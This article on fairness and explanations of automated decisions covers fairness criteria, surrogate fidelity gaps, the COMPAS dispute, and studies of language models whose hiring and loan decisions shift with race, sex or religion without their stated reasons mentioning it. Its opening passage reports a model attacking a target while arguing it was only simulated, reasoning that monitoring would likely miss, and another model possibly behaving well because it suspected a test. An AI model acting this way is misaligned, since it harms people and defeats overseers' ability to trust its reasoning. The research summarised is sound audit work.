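The reasons Mythos 5 gave were also evidence against it. It often said that its target was simulated, and cited evidence that fitted a real person equally well. Järviniemi and colleagues found many such invalid arguments in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the target was not real. If these were honest mistakes, some would probably have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers suggest that the model used a form of motivated reasoning, although they cannot trace its cause without knowing more about the training. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might well have accepted it. Anthropic concluded that its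 own monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

The replays are limited evidence because models sometimes suspected that they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, did not attack in any replay. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. If so, its good conduct there is also weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

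## Which fairness criteria can an explanation check?

A bad reason such as "patient ID" reveals a faulty model, but a discriminatory model's reasons may be true and ordinary. Whether an explanation can expose discrimination depends on the definition of fairness. An explanation of one decision can show that a model used a protected attribute, such as race or sex. We have to count decisions about many people to find out whether the model approves two groups at equal rates or makes errors about them equally often. Other definitions of fairness depend on causes outside the model, which neither explanations nor counts can establish.

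### Four criteria

Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of fairness, which Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, and Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review. Suppose that a lender's model *b* receives an applicant's sex and the rest of the application, *x*, and either approves or refuses the loan. Four common criteria are:

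- Not using a protected attribute: *b*(*x*, woman) = *b*(*x*, man) for every *x*. Changing the recorded sex, and nothing else, never changes the decision.
- Equal approval rates: P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man). This is also called statistical or demographic parity.
- Equal error rates: P(approved | woman, would repay) = P(approved | man, would repay), and the same for people who would not repay. The two equations together are called equalized odds, and the one for people who would repay is called equal opportunity.
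- Counterfactual fairness: *b*(*x*, woman) = *b*(*x*′, man), where *x*′ is what the same woman's application would have contained if she had been a man. Her income, job and working hours might all have been different. The same must hold for men, with the sexes reversed.

Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual explanations have little in common beyond the name. As Fragkathoulas and colleagues point out, a counterfactual explanation gives changes that would reverse a decision, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns the effects of changing one attribute. Checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what.

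### A rule that ignores sex

Suppose that the lender's model approves everyone who works full-time and refuses everyone who works part-time. One hundred women and one hundred men apply:

| | Women who would repay | Women who would not | Men who would repay | Men who would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time (approved) | 25 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Part-time (refused) | 25 | 35 | 10 | 10 |

A lender correctly tells a woman by letter that it declined her application because she works part-time. A paired test that changed only the recorded sex would leave the decision the same for her and every other applicant, because the model does not use this protected attribute.

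It still fails two of the other criteria. It approves 40% of the women and 80% of the men. Among people who would repay, it approves 25 of 50 women (50%) and 40 of 50 men (80%). Among those who would not, the figures are 30% and 80%. The letter gives no hint of this, because it would be just as true if equal numbers of women and men worked part-time. (Whether part-time work is an acceptable reason for a refusal is a separate question.)

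Counterfactual fairness depends on why more women work part-time. If the whole difference arises because families expect women to look after children, then 40 of the 60 refused women would have worked full-time if they had been men, assuming nobody would have switched the other way, and the model is unfair to those 40. But if the difference comes from who applied, perhaps because the lender advertised in a magazine for part-time workers that mostly women read, the refused women might have worked part-time as men too. The applications, decisions and letters could be identical in both cases.

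The kinds of evidence therefore differ in what they can check:

| Criterion | One explanation | Many explanations | Outcome statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using a protected attribute | Can prove a violation, but not compliance | Can make violations unlikely | No, because other inputs may account for a difference |
| Equal approval rates | No | Only if they reveal the decisions, which one could count directly | Yes |
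| Equal error rates | No | No | Yes, if someone knows who would have repaid |
| Counterfactual fairness | Can show a violation, but only with a causal model | Only with a causal model | Only with a causal model |

The condition on error rates is hard to meet, because a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. From its own records, this lender would know only that 25 of the 40 women it approved repaid (62.5%), compared with 40 of the 80 men (50%). These two rates would be equal under what Popoola and Sheppard call predictive parity, so the lender fails that criterion as well. They also note that equal approval rates, equal error rates and calibration (predicted risks that match actual frequencies) cannot all hold when groups repay at different rates. That conflict doesn't excuse this lender, because half of each group would repay.

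### Why low importance for sex is not enough

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles and found seven recurring claims about how explanations promote fairness, including claims that they help people report unfairness, find its sources or reduce it. Many of the articles were vague about which kind of fairness they meant, or credited explanation methods with abilities the methods lack.

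Deck and colleagues discuss several errors, including treating a low importance score for a protected attribute, from a method such as LIME or SHAP, as a guarantee of equal approval rates. They say that a low score is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal rates. It isn't sufficient in the case of the part-time rule, where an explanation faithful to the model would give sex no importance even though approval rates differ by 40 percentage points.

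A model doesn't have to ignore sex to approve men and women at equal rates. Suppose the lender also approves 40 of the 60 part-time women by lottery. Women's approval rate rises to 80%, the same as men's. On average, about 83% of the women who would repay now get a loan, compared with 80% of the men who would repay. But the model now uses sex, because part-time men cannot enter the lottery, and a faithful explanation would show this.

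Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) observe in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* that many methods for making models fairer deliberately use the protected attribute. If an explanation of such a model gives that attribute zero importance, this might be a warning sign, or the explanation might have assigned the attribute's influence to a correlated input, as surrogates can do.

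In this example, part-time work is a proxy for sex, meaning a permitted input that correlates with a protected attribute. Fragkathoulas and colleagues mention postcodes, personality tests and keywords in job applications as possible proxies for race, disability and gender. An explanation can name a proxy without showing that it is one. To recognize the proxy, an applicant who reads "part-time work" in an explanation also needs to know that 60% of the women and 20% of the men work part-time.

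Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, reviewed four ways of explaining models, including LIME and an IBM toolkit, and found that none had a function for examining protected attributes. They warned that users could easily overlook proxies for those attributes.

Treating non-use as the whole of fairness also involves a moral assumption. Deck and colleagues cite the argument that it attributes differences between groups to personal choice rather than injustice. In the example, this means assuming that the women freely chose to work part-time. Deck and colleagues also warn that suppressing a protected attribute can make a model less fair, because the same input may predict different things for different groups. For instance, richer students can pay for coaching and retake an admissions test, so a richer and a poorer student with the same score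 may have different chances of doing well at college.

The lender's data has such a difference. Half of the men would repay whether they work part-time or full-time, but only 42% of part-time women would repay, compared with 62.5% of full-time women. A model that used sex could therefore stop refusing part-time men, but this would widen the gap in approval rates. Whether using the attribute makes a model fairer depends on the case.

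### Explanations that fit one group better

A surrogate can also be more accurate for one group than another. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a different threshold for each group. Suppose it approves women with a score above 6 and men with a score above 5. If there are as many women as men, a simple surrogate that ignores sex will put the threshold at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. It will predict approval for a woman with a score of 5.7, although the model rejects her. When Dai and colleagues made one group 27% of the population, LIME put the threshold close to the majority's, so the explanations were much worse for the minority.

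Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences on four real datasets. They trained neural networks and simpler logistic regression models, then explained them with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates that imitate the whole model. One of these was a small decision tree and the other a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. For the neural networks, the average difference between groups in fidelity (how often a surrogate matches the model), in percentage points, was:

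| Prediction and groups compared | LIME | Decision tree | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 20.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 12.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Reoffending, by race | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

For the bar exam, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below its average. Overall fidelity alone would not have shown this. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. LIME's fidelity gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, perhaps because that model is closer to the linear models LIME fits.

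SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its values then add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short. Training the explanation methods to do better on difficult cases or small groups narrowed some gaps but did not eliminate them.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how a surrogate's errors affect a check of approval rates. Let *g* be the surrogate, and let the gap be women's approval rate minus men's. Then

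gap(*g*) − gap(*b*) = (average of *g* − *b* among women) − (average of *g* − *b* among men)

where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Suppose a surrogate for the part-time rule approves the 40 full-time women plus 10 others, but only 74 of the 80 full-time men. Its fidelity is 90% for women, 94% for men and 92% overall. Its average error is +0.10 for women and −0.06 for men, so it understates the gap by 16 points. Someone who relied on it would find approval rates of 50% and 74%, when the real ones are 40% and 80%.

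Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so a surrogate can explain individual decisions about a group badly and still estimate the group's approval rate well. This seems to have happened with the income data. LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. LIME would have estimated the overall difference in how the model treated men and women almost correctly, while giving many people of one sex an explanation that did not match the model's prediction for them.

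Deck and colleagues regard unequal explanation quality as unfair in itself. It could also affect decisions, since a simulation by Balagopalan and colleagues suggests that people who rely on these explanations may decide less accurately about some groups than others.

### The dispute over race in COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a secret formula that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against black people. Part of its evidence was a surrogate, a regression that predicted scores in Broward County, Florida, from race, age, criminal history and other factors. Race had a large coefficient, so ProPublica concluded that black defendants received higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants.

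Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated the regression and also found a large coefficient for race, but they rejected the conclusion. The regression assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. The company that makes COMPAS, Northpointe, had published a formula that implied the same thing. (Race does not appear in the formula.)

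To test this assumption, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. These should belong to people with no criminal history, whose scores depend almost entirely on age. If the formula were right, they would lie on a straight line. Instead they lay on a curve, falling by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

A straight line fitted to such a curve is too low for the youngest defendants. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white ones, so the regression could attribute the extra points to race even if COMPAS gave no weight to race or its proxies. Rudin and colleagues therefore subtracted their estimate of the age curve and used four kinds of model to predict the rest of the score. The typical errors for the general reoffending score were:

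| Kind of model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Knowing a defendant's race reduced the error by less than 3%. Rudin and colleagues inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The analysis by Rudin and colleagues shows that ProPublica's regression did not establish that COMPAS depends on race, but it does not rule this out. Their models without race still included criminal history, which correlates with race in this data and could partly stand in for it. They also lacked the questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, which COMPAS uses and they expected to correlate strongly with race. They acknowledge that only the company could verify their hypotheses. They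 mention another analysis that considered every surrogate that imitates COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race. Reporting this range is more suitable when several surrogates fit about equally well.

The company replied that the published formula was an informal description for practitioners. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), the researchers took this as a sign that the score may indeed depend nonlinearly on age. The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link between the score and criminal history, which had seemed weak in their first analysis, became somewhat clearer. The results of their reconstruction therefore depended on a detail that no outsider could have confirmed.

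*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, another response to ProPublica, likewise concluded that the report had failed to show racial bias. But ProPublica had also compared error rates between black and white defendants, which required only the scores and later criminal records. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by this measure. They argue that the comparison is invalid because it doesn't adjust for age and criminal history, which ProPublica's own regression had treated as legitimate factors. Someone who requires equal error rates could reply that the age-only model is unfair too, just as the part-time rule is, and even a perfect surrogate for COMPAS would not settle that disagreement.

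### Can black-box methods certify fairness?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that explanation methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". A model is procedurally fair, in their sense, if it applies the same criteria to everyone, whatever the results. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. Both get a loan, but according to the explanations, the model penalised one more heavily for debt and rewarded the other more generously for income.

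Their formal condition concerns the explanation *E*. Among people with the same relevant features *x*, which exclude the protected attribute and its proxies, the explanations should have the same distribution in each group:

P(*E* | *x*, woman) = P(*E* | *x*, man)

The proof sketch describes a deceptive program that behaves like a fair model on the inputs an auditor tries and like an unfair model on real applications. The auditor would get the same explanations for a fair model, so the explanations cannot certify fairness.

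This argument works if the program can recognise the auditor's inputs. LIME and SHAP make that easier because they create combinations of features that no real applicant has. But by assumption the program treats real applications unfairly, so an auditor who tests it on real applications can observe this. Changing only the sex on a real application usually produces another realistic one.

The definition of fairness also limits the result, because it depends only on the explanations people receive. Under this definition, two models that gave everyone the same explanations would both be fair or both be unfair. The proof works only if the explanations match on the auditor's inputs and differ elsewhere.

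An honest auditor could prove that the part-time rule ignores sex by running it four times, since it has only two inputs, each with two values. For a realistic model, the auditor has to sample. If changing the recorded sex would alter the decision for 1% of applicants, 300 paired tests on randomly chosen applications would miss this about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean result would therefore be good evidence that recorded sex rarely changes the model's decisions, but not proof that it never does. It also wouldn't apply to a different model that the lender installed later.

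Popoola and Sheppard also argue that because each person in the data has only one value of the protected attribute, even unlimited data about outputs cannot show how the model would have treated the same person with another value. This is an obstacle to checking counterfactual fairness, but anyone who can run the model can still check whether it uses the recorded attribute by changing that value and comparing the outputs.

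The obstacle would also remain if we had full access to the system. The part-time rule is completely transparent, but reading it does not show why more women work part-time.

The claim is correct if "certify" means proving that a deceptive deployer's model is fair in every case. Black-box tests may still find unfairness, and counting real decisions may still establish approval rates. Procedural fairness can also require more than equal treatment by the model. Deck and colleagues cite an account that includes the ability to correct mistakes, which requires something like an appeals process.

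### Finding discrimination and finding its source

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether we need to understand algorithms to use them responsibly. On this view, people usually want an interpretable algorithm to serve a further goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and they can often pursue that goal directly. For example, to find out whether a lender disadvantages women, we can compare its decisions about women and men. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

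For equal approval rates, Krishnan's argument seems right. The figures of 40% and 80% reveal the disparity without any explanation, while accurate refusal letters would reveal it only if someone counted them. Outcome data are less useful for detecting whether a model uses a protected attribute. A rule about working hours and a rule about sex could both produce approval rates of 40% and 80%, and the lender that ran a lottery for women had equal approval rates even though it used applicants' sex in its decisions.

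Explanations can also help find the source of a disparity, which Fragkathoulas and colleagues list as one of the main uses of explanations in work on fairness. A lender that wants to reduce the gap has to know which part of the model to change. In the simple example, the lender's records would be enough, since they show that everyone it refused worked part-time. But if the model had thirty inputs, and part-time workers also had lower incomes and shorter job histories, the records alone might not separate these factors. The lender could then run the model on the refused women's applications, changing only their working hours, to see how much of the gap depended on that input.

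This use of explanations is compatible with Krishnan's view, because changing inputs and counting decisions doesn't require anyone to interpret the algorithm. But Deck and colleagues point out that anyone searching for the source of unfairness has to start from a definition of fairness, and often from causal assumptions that may be false. Some critics they cite doubt that we can sensibly imagine changing a person's sex while treating its social consequences as separate effects, because those consequences are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society.

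Counterfactual explanations can reveal a further disparity that approval rates miss. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a measure called burden, the average distance between people in a group and their nearest counterfactuals:

Burden(*G*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ distance(*x*, *x*′)

Here *G* contains the refused members of a group, and *x*′ is the altered application that the model would approve. Suppose another lender requires an income of £30,000 and refuses half of the women and half of the men. The approval rates are equal, but if the refused women earn £20,000 on average and the refused men £28,000, the burden is £10,000 for women and £2,000 for men. Deck and colleagues caution that a deployer can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide such differences.

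Even after a lender has traced a disparity to part-time work, it may not know why 60 of the women and only 20 of the men work part-time. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that some outputs need to be explained by social structures as well as by the model. For the part-time rule, that might mean studying who looks after children and which employers offer full-time jobs. Anyone building the causal model that counterfactual fairness requires would need the same facts.

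## Do language models mention the attributes that sway their decisions about people?

In experiments where language models screen applications for jobs, loans or university places, race, sex and religion often shift the models' decisions by a few percentage points, but the models seldom mention this in the reasons they write. Researchers detect these shifts with paired tests, for instance by changing only the applicant's name. They then check whether the model's reasons for each decision mention the attribute that made the difference.

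### One résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether an employer should interview candidates for IT jobs. They took real résumés and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

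The instructions seemed to work in short prompts, where the interview rates of four open models for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, and whenever they appeared they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Some of the added text came from Meta's careers page, which praises diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted those passages.

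The gaps also depended on how the models were asked to answer. With Meta's description in the prompt, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned briefly before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested only one of these prompts could easily have been wrong about the others.

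Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained in long reasoning. It recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, with no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

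One of these résumés described about twenty years of technical work, mostly in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, Claude noted the government background but called the core skills transferable, and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths, then counted the government background and the lack of experience at a modern technology company against him, and rejected him. A sensible recruiter could have written either assessment, and someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect anything. But the military background cannot explain why the decisions differed, because both candidates had it. (Chance might explain a single pair like this one, though not a gap of 10 points over many résumés.)

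### Searching for factors nobody thought of

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for what they call unverbalized biases. An unverbalized bias is a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but is rarely cited in its stated reasons. Their method needs only the model's inputs and outputs:

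1. Propose factors. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these thirty and suggests factors that might sway a biased reader, such as the applicant's gender or tone. It does not see any decisions.
2. Write paired inputs. A second language model rewrites each application in two versions, one that adds the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third discards factors whose two versions differ in other ways as well. This step eliminated 42% of the candidates.
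3. Drop factors that the model cites openly. The model under test decides the original applications. If its chains of thought give a factor as a reason in more than 30% of them, the search drops that factor.
4. Count flipped decisions. The model decides both versions of each application, and the program counts the pairs in which it approved only one. If the reasons for these flipped decisions cite the factor more than 30% of the time, the search drops it here too.
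5. Test whether the flips go mainly in one direction.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with two identical decisions. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the model approved only the version with the factor, and *c* the number in which it approved only the other. If the factor makes no difference, any flips are due to chance and should go either way equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

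*z* = (*a* − *c*) / √(*a* + *c*)

Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs of loan applications, and the two versions in each pair differ only in whether the applicant is a woman or a man. It approves only the woman in 70 pairs and only the man in 30. The approval rate is therefore higher for women by (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points, and *z* = 40 / √100 = 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in 100,000.

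Testing many factors requires a stricter threshold than testing one. If a researcher tests 50 irrelevant factors and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, she should expect two or three false discoveries. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of factors (the Bonferroni correction), which gives a threshold of 0.1% for each of 50 factors. The split of 70 to 30 passes easily. A split of 60 to 40 gives *z* = 2, which would pass if only one factor were tested but fails when there are 50.

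### Results for hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models and three tasks, with 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. It found 52 unverbalized biases, some of which were different versions of the same factor. The table gives the largest shift of each type, in percentage points, with the group or quality that it favoured:

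| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black candidates 3.3 | Women 2.1, good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | Minorities 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Minorities 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.8, good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 3.0, Black candidates 3.4 | Women 1.7 | Women 2.7, minorities 2.9 |
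| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black candidates 3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Women 3.7, Black candidates 5.1, Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2, minorities 2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 5.1, Black candidates 3.7 | Minorities 6.0, minority religions 3.7 | Minorities 4.6 |

Every shift by sex favoured women, and every shift by race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite bias, but they have no direct evidence for this.

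When a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation was added to a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. Where changing the religion flipped the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by his creditworthiness when it approved the loan.

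In another pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that this was far more than janitors usually earn, flagged possible fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan. Both remarks are true, and a loan officer might reasonably make either, but an officer who applied one standard to everyone would have made the same remark in both cases.

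Models can also disclose an influence on their decisions in one task but rarely mention it in another. Good English changed one model's hiring decisions by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table. The model cited it in 79% of its chains of thought, so it was not an unverbalized bias. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B cited good English in 1% of responses. An auditor who has seen a model discuss applicants' English in hiring therefore cannot assume that it will do so in lending.

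The search drops any factor that a model cites often, so a factor with a blank in the table may still have affected the model's decisions. This matters most for Grok, which mentions race and sex much more often than the other models. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour because it would add diversity. That reason may be unfair, but readers can see it and object to it.

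### How strong is the evidence?

The shifts are small, averaging 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 include zero, even though all 52 passed a strict test. This is probably because the interval formula treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants, whereas McNemar's test uses the pairing between them, which makes it more sensitive. The direction of the shifts is therefore better established than their size. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a shift by sex every time and one by ethnicity only twice, but no run contradicted another.

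The paired versions sometimes differ in more than the factor being tested. In the example for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "just relax", while the formal one wants to take his family, so the model might have been responding to the mention of family. Changing a name or pronoun is less likely to introduce other differences, so the results on sex and race are more convincing than those on style. The researchers also checked the finding about Spanish by substituting other languages in small preliminary tests. French and German had almost no effect, which suggests that the models were responding to an ethnic association and not simply to a second language.

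Another language model judges whether the reasons cite a factor. On 100 examples, this judge agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. It tended to mark factors as cited when people did not, so the search probably misses more unverbalized biases than it falsely reports. Separately, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the preference. The search detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and missed the other six because the judge classified them as cited.

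The rule for counting citations also counts a statement that a factor is irrelevant as citing it. If a model wrote that it was disregarding an applicant's ethnicity, but ethnicity still swayed its decision, the search would drop the case, treating the influence as openly stated. Yet the model's statement would mislead a reader more than not mentioning ethnicity.

The citation rates also include flips caused by chance, where a model that doesn't mention the attribute has left nothing out. In the example with 70 flips one way and 30 the other, chance probably accounts for the 30 and for about 30 of the 70, which leaves 40 that the applicant's sex caused. If the model's reasons mentioned sex in 12 of the 100 flips, the rate among those 40 could be as high as 30%. The figure of 12.4% for religion may therefore understate how often Claude mentioned religion when it mattered. The correction makes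 little difference for ethnicity, which Claude cited in 1.7% of flips. The published results imply about 120 flips in favour of minorities and 30 against, so the rate among the flips that ethnicity caused would still be only about 3%.

Small shifts in decisions may also explain why Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations were no more misleading when race or sex changed. If race alters three decisions in a hundred, explanations that omit it will hardly affect an average over all hundred.

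Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not. A lender that gives weight to an applicant's religion violates the criterion that decisions not use protected attributes, whichever religion benefits. A preference for formal writing is harder to judge, because a lender might learn something about the applicant from formality, or it might only reflect schooling. The researchers leave that judgement to whoever uses the method, and describe each result as a candidate for further audit rather than a finding of discrimination.

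### Other résumé studies disagree about direction

Not all models favour women and minorities. The direction of the bias depends on what the researcher asks, what the résumé contains and how the job advertisement is worded.

Pay is the most consistent exception. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave several older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same résumés with male and female names or pronouns. The models were about 14% more likely to hire the women and generally rated them as better qualified. But when asked separately what to pay, most of the models offered the women less. Someone who audited only hiring would have concluded that these models favoured women.

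Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar gap in salary estimates. They gave 2,484 résumés to five models, each tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert. In all ten combinations, the male versions received higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The male versions also described candidates with words like "decisive", and the female versions with words like "empathetic". To separate the effects of gender markers and wording, the researchers swapped the wording on 300 résumés. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate significantly in four of eight cases, by about $900 to $1,700, and male-coded wording raised it in all eight.

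Keita and colleagues also had the models write short recommendations for the same candidates and measured how often these used warm or assertive adjectives. Changing only the name, title and pronouns made a significant difference in one of sixteen comparisons. The language of the recommendations therefore showed almost no sign of bias, although the same change had moved several of the salaries. The models wrote the recommendations in response to a separate request, so the recommendations justify hiring the candidate but do not explain the salary.

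*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men in a different setting. It tested 18 models on Singaporean résumés without names, in which languages, hobbies and activities still hinted at ethnicity and sex. The models favoured candidates when these details suggested they were Chinese or Caucasian men.

The wording of the job advertisement can matter too. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six small models rated how well a job suited a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10. Women averaged 7.53 when the advertisement used words such as "supportive" and 6.72 when it used words such as "competitive". Men's scores fell only from 7.11 to 6.85, which could be chance. The researchers also compared advertisements that welcomed underrepresented groups with ones that asked for "seamless cultural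 fit" and a polished style:

| Candidate | Welcoming advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi say the second kind of advertisement penalises non-White candidates, whose scores did fall most. But White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds. Whether these models are biased against Black candidates depends on whether one compares those candidates' scores with White candidates' scores or with their own under the other kind of advertisement.

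### Removing names and forbidding bias

An employer who knows about such shifts could tell the model to ignore sex and race, or delete that information before the model sees it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared the two remedies in a Japanese setting. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one from 1 to 10 under twelve male and twelve female names. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average, and the effect was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

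The instruction, written in Japanese, was to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The effect fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could be chance, and the effect for Llama became statistically significant. Removing the name worked much better, eliminating 0.135 points of a 0.139-point effect in the four models that could be compared. GPT-4o was left out because it refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

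This success was largely due to the design. The male and female versions differed only in the name, so once the software had removed it, the prompts were identical and any difference in their scores was random. The result confirms that the models inferred the candidate's sex from the name, but not that removing names would be enough for real résumés, where men and women may also differ in their clubs, hobbies or career breaks.

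The Singaporean résumés had no names, yet the models still favoured some groups. The languages a candidate spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to reveal sex. *Beyond the Name* (2026) points out that software can delete names, nationalities and declared languages by rule because each has its own field, unlike a sentence about volunteering at a community festival. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network at a historically Black university over those from universities with mostly White students.

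The Japanese experiment tested only one wording, but other studies also give evidence against relying on instructions. Karvonen and Marks used four instructions that worked in simple prompts but failed in realistic ones. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither appealing to diversity, equity and inclusion nor asking the model to explain its answer reliably reduced bias. Tan and colleagues report that asking for explanations may even increase it. In the experiment with Meta's careers page, however, brief reasoning removed the racial gap until the prompt became more selective. Requiring reasons may therefore change a model's decisions, but employers can't count on it to reduce bias.

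Developers with access to a model's internals can also reduce these gaps by editing its internal activity. Karvonen and Marks found one direction in that activity that corresponded to race and another that corresponded to sex, and held the activity along each at a neutral midpoint while the model processed a résumé. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The same edit also reduced the advantage of candidates from historically Black universities, even though the researchers had derived it from other data. This is evidence that race, and not just the universities' prestige, had influenced the decisions, although there was no sign of this in the models' written reasons.

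### What silence is worth

If a model rarely mentions religion when it determines a decision, an explanation that leaves it out should reassure the applicant very little. Suppose that religion determines the outcome of 40 out of 1,000 loan applications, and that the model mentions it in 12.4% of those cases and never in the others. About 5 explanations will then mention religion and 995 will not. Religion determined the outcome in about 35 of those 995 cases, so an applicant whose explanation omits religion should lower her estimate of the chance that it determined her outcome only from 4% to 3.5%.

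If a model usually mentioned the attributes that changed its decisions, leaving one out would be stronger evidence that it hadn't mattered. Suppose the model cited religion in 79% of the cases where it was decisive, as often as one model cited good English in hiring. Then only about 8 of the 968 explanations that don't mention religion would conceal its influence, and the chance of such concealment would fall to 0.9%. But an applicant can't tell from reading explanations whether a model is this reliable. Someone has to change the attribute, see which decisions flip, and count how often the explanations for those decisions mention it.

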